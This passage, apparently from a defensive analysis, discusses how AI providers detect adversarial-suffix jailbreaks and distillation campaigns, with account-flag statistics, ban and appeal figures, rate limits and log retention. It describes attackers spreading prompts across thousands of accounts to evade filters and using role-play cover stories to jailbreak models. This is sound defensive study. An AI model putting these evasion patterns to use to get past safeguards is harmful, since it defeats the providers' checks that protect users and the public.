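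Besides examining the prompts, Anthropic used IP addresses and request metadata to help identify who was behind all three campaigns. In the smallest, with over 150,000 exchanges, the accounts also shared payment methods and sent traffic at coordinated times. A batch of 100,000 suffix prompts would be similar in size, so a provider could look for the same signs. However, Anthropic doesn't say how many exchanges took place before it noticed each campaign, and it can't count the campaigns it missed.

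The case also shows how widely an attacker can spread the work. If they divided 100,000 suffix prompts among 24,000 accounts, each account would send only about four. At a 30% detection rate, roughly 2,000 accounts would still get at least three flags. A legitimate user with four requests would get that many about once in 250 million cases, if flags were independent. The share of an account's prompts that the filter flags can therefore be more informative than the number of flags.

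Rate limits, which cap how often an account can send requests, slow a batch down or force the attacker to open more accounts. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes attackers who register accounts automatically and switch between them to avoid usage limits. Google disables malicious accounts when it finds them. In the distillation case, new accounts replaced the banned ones, and one reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once, mixing the campaign's traffic with that of unrelated customers. A limit per account is therefore a weak defence by itself, though each extra account gives the provider another payment method or address to compare.

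Anthropic (2026) reports banning 1.45 million accounts from July to December 2025, up from 690,000 in the first half of the year (Anthropic, 2025). The later total averages about 240,000 a month, so 15,000 more accounts to review would be a modest addition, though that depends on how many of the existing bans are automatic. Both totals cover every kind of violation, including use from unsupported countries.

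Users appealed 52,000 of the bans in the second half of 2025, and Anthropic reversed 1,700, or 3.3% of the appeals. The error rate for all bans could be different, because more than 96% of the banned accounts never appealed. Some of their owners may have been innocent and opened another account instead, while others knew they had broken the rules.

An account's owner isn't always the attacker. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who stole a company's API key, the code that gives software access to the model, and used it for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations. Closing the account would have punished the company whose key was stolen. When activity suddenly changes on an account with a long record of legitimate use, the provider should consider cancelling the key and contacting the owner before closing the account.

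Each company also sees only part of the activity. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), harmful activity is seldom limited to one platform, and some groups use several AI models. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes an investigation that began with a lead from WhatsApp. OpenAI then passed further signals to other companies and the authorities. Anthropic also shares technical indicators of distillation with other AI companies and cloud providers. For suffixes, details that link accounts would probably be more useful to share than the strings, because the strings are easy to replace.

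All of this depends on keeping records of users' prompts, which can leave the provider's control. In its account of government requests, Anthropic gives the example of a US agency asking it to preserve data for 90 days, although such a request doesn't by itself require disclosure. A provider could store only the number of flags per account and delete the prompts, but then a reviewer couldn't tell an attacker from a security researcher. Keeping the flagged prompts for a short, fixed period is a reasonable compromise, although the provider would miss attacks spread over a longer time.

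### Suffixes in real misuse

Most jailbreaks that providers describe in their threat reports are much simpler than generated suffixes. In Google's examples from May 2026, attackers told Gemini to act as a security expert and gave it a cover story in plain language. One group, APT45, sent thousands of repetitive prompts, but used them to analyse known software vulnerabilities.

Google reported similar findings in January 2025. According to Computer Weekly, Google had observed a "handful" of low-effort attempts using publicly known jailbreak prompts. TechTarget quotes Google as saying it had not observed "any original or persistent attempts" by attackers to use prompt attacks.

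This fits what security researchers have noticed about machine learning in general. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System to Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025), a study of Gmail's malware filter, notes that there are very few cases of real attackers using gradient-based methods to cause harm on a production system. It gives the usual explanation that such methods are rarely the easiest way for an attacker to reach the goal. Templates take little effort to use, which supports this explanation. But a person with a finished generator doesn't have to compute any gradients, so the explanation would be much weaker if a generator that worked well on current models became easy to obtain.

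The reports are weak evidence about how often people try suffixes. Anthropic says the cases in its September 2026 report "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel activity it has found. A batch of suffixes that fails harms nobody, so it would be unlikely to appear in such a report. Another Anthropic study covers 832 accounts banned for malicious cyber activity over a year. Anthropic calls these "just a subset" of the total, chosen because it had enough detail about them. Someone who sent 50 suffixes and gave up would leave little to analyse, so their account would probably be left out.

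Successful attacks can also go unreported, because providers can report only what they detect, and a suffix that gets past every filter may leave no flag. Investigators who find the attacker's account may describe the scam or the malware without mentioning how the prompts got past the model's refusals. Google reports that underground services such as Xanthorox claim to have their own models but run on jailbroken commercial systems. Such a service needs jailbreaks that keep working, so its operators would have more reason than most attackers to use a suffix generator.

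Suffixes in a provider's logs wouldn't prove misuse either. OpenAI could hardly have distinguished Rajput and Subramanyam's test of GPT-4o from an attack by the prompts alone.

A provider could get a much better estimate by running a windowed perplexity filter over a random sample of refused prompts and having someone read whatever the filter flags. If a sample of 30,000 contained no random-looking suffixes, such suffixes would make up less than 0.01% of refusals, with 95% confidence. The estimate would leave out readable suffixes, as well as suffixes that worked, because the model didn't refuse those prompts. To look for suffixes that worked, the provider could also sample harmful answers that a later review had found. The provider would also need to separate out known research accounts before publishing a figure for misuse.
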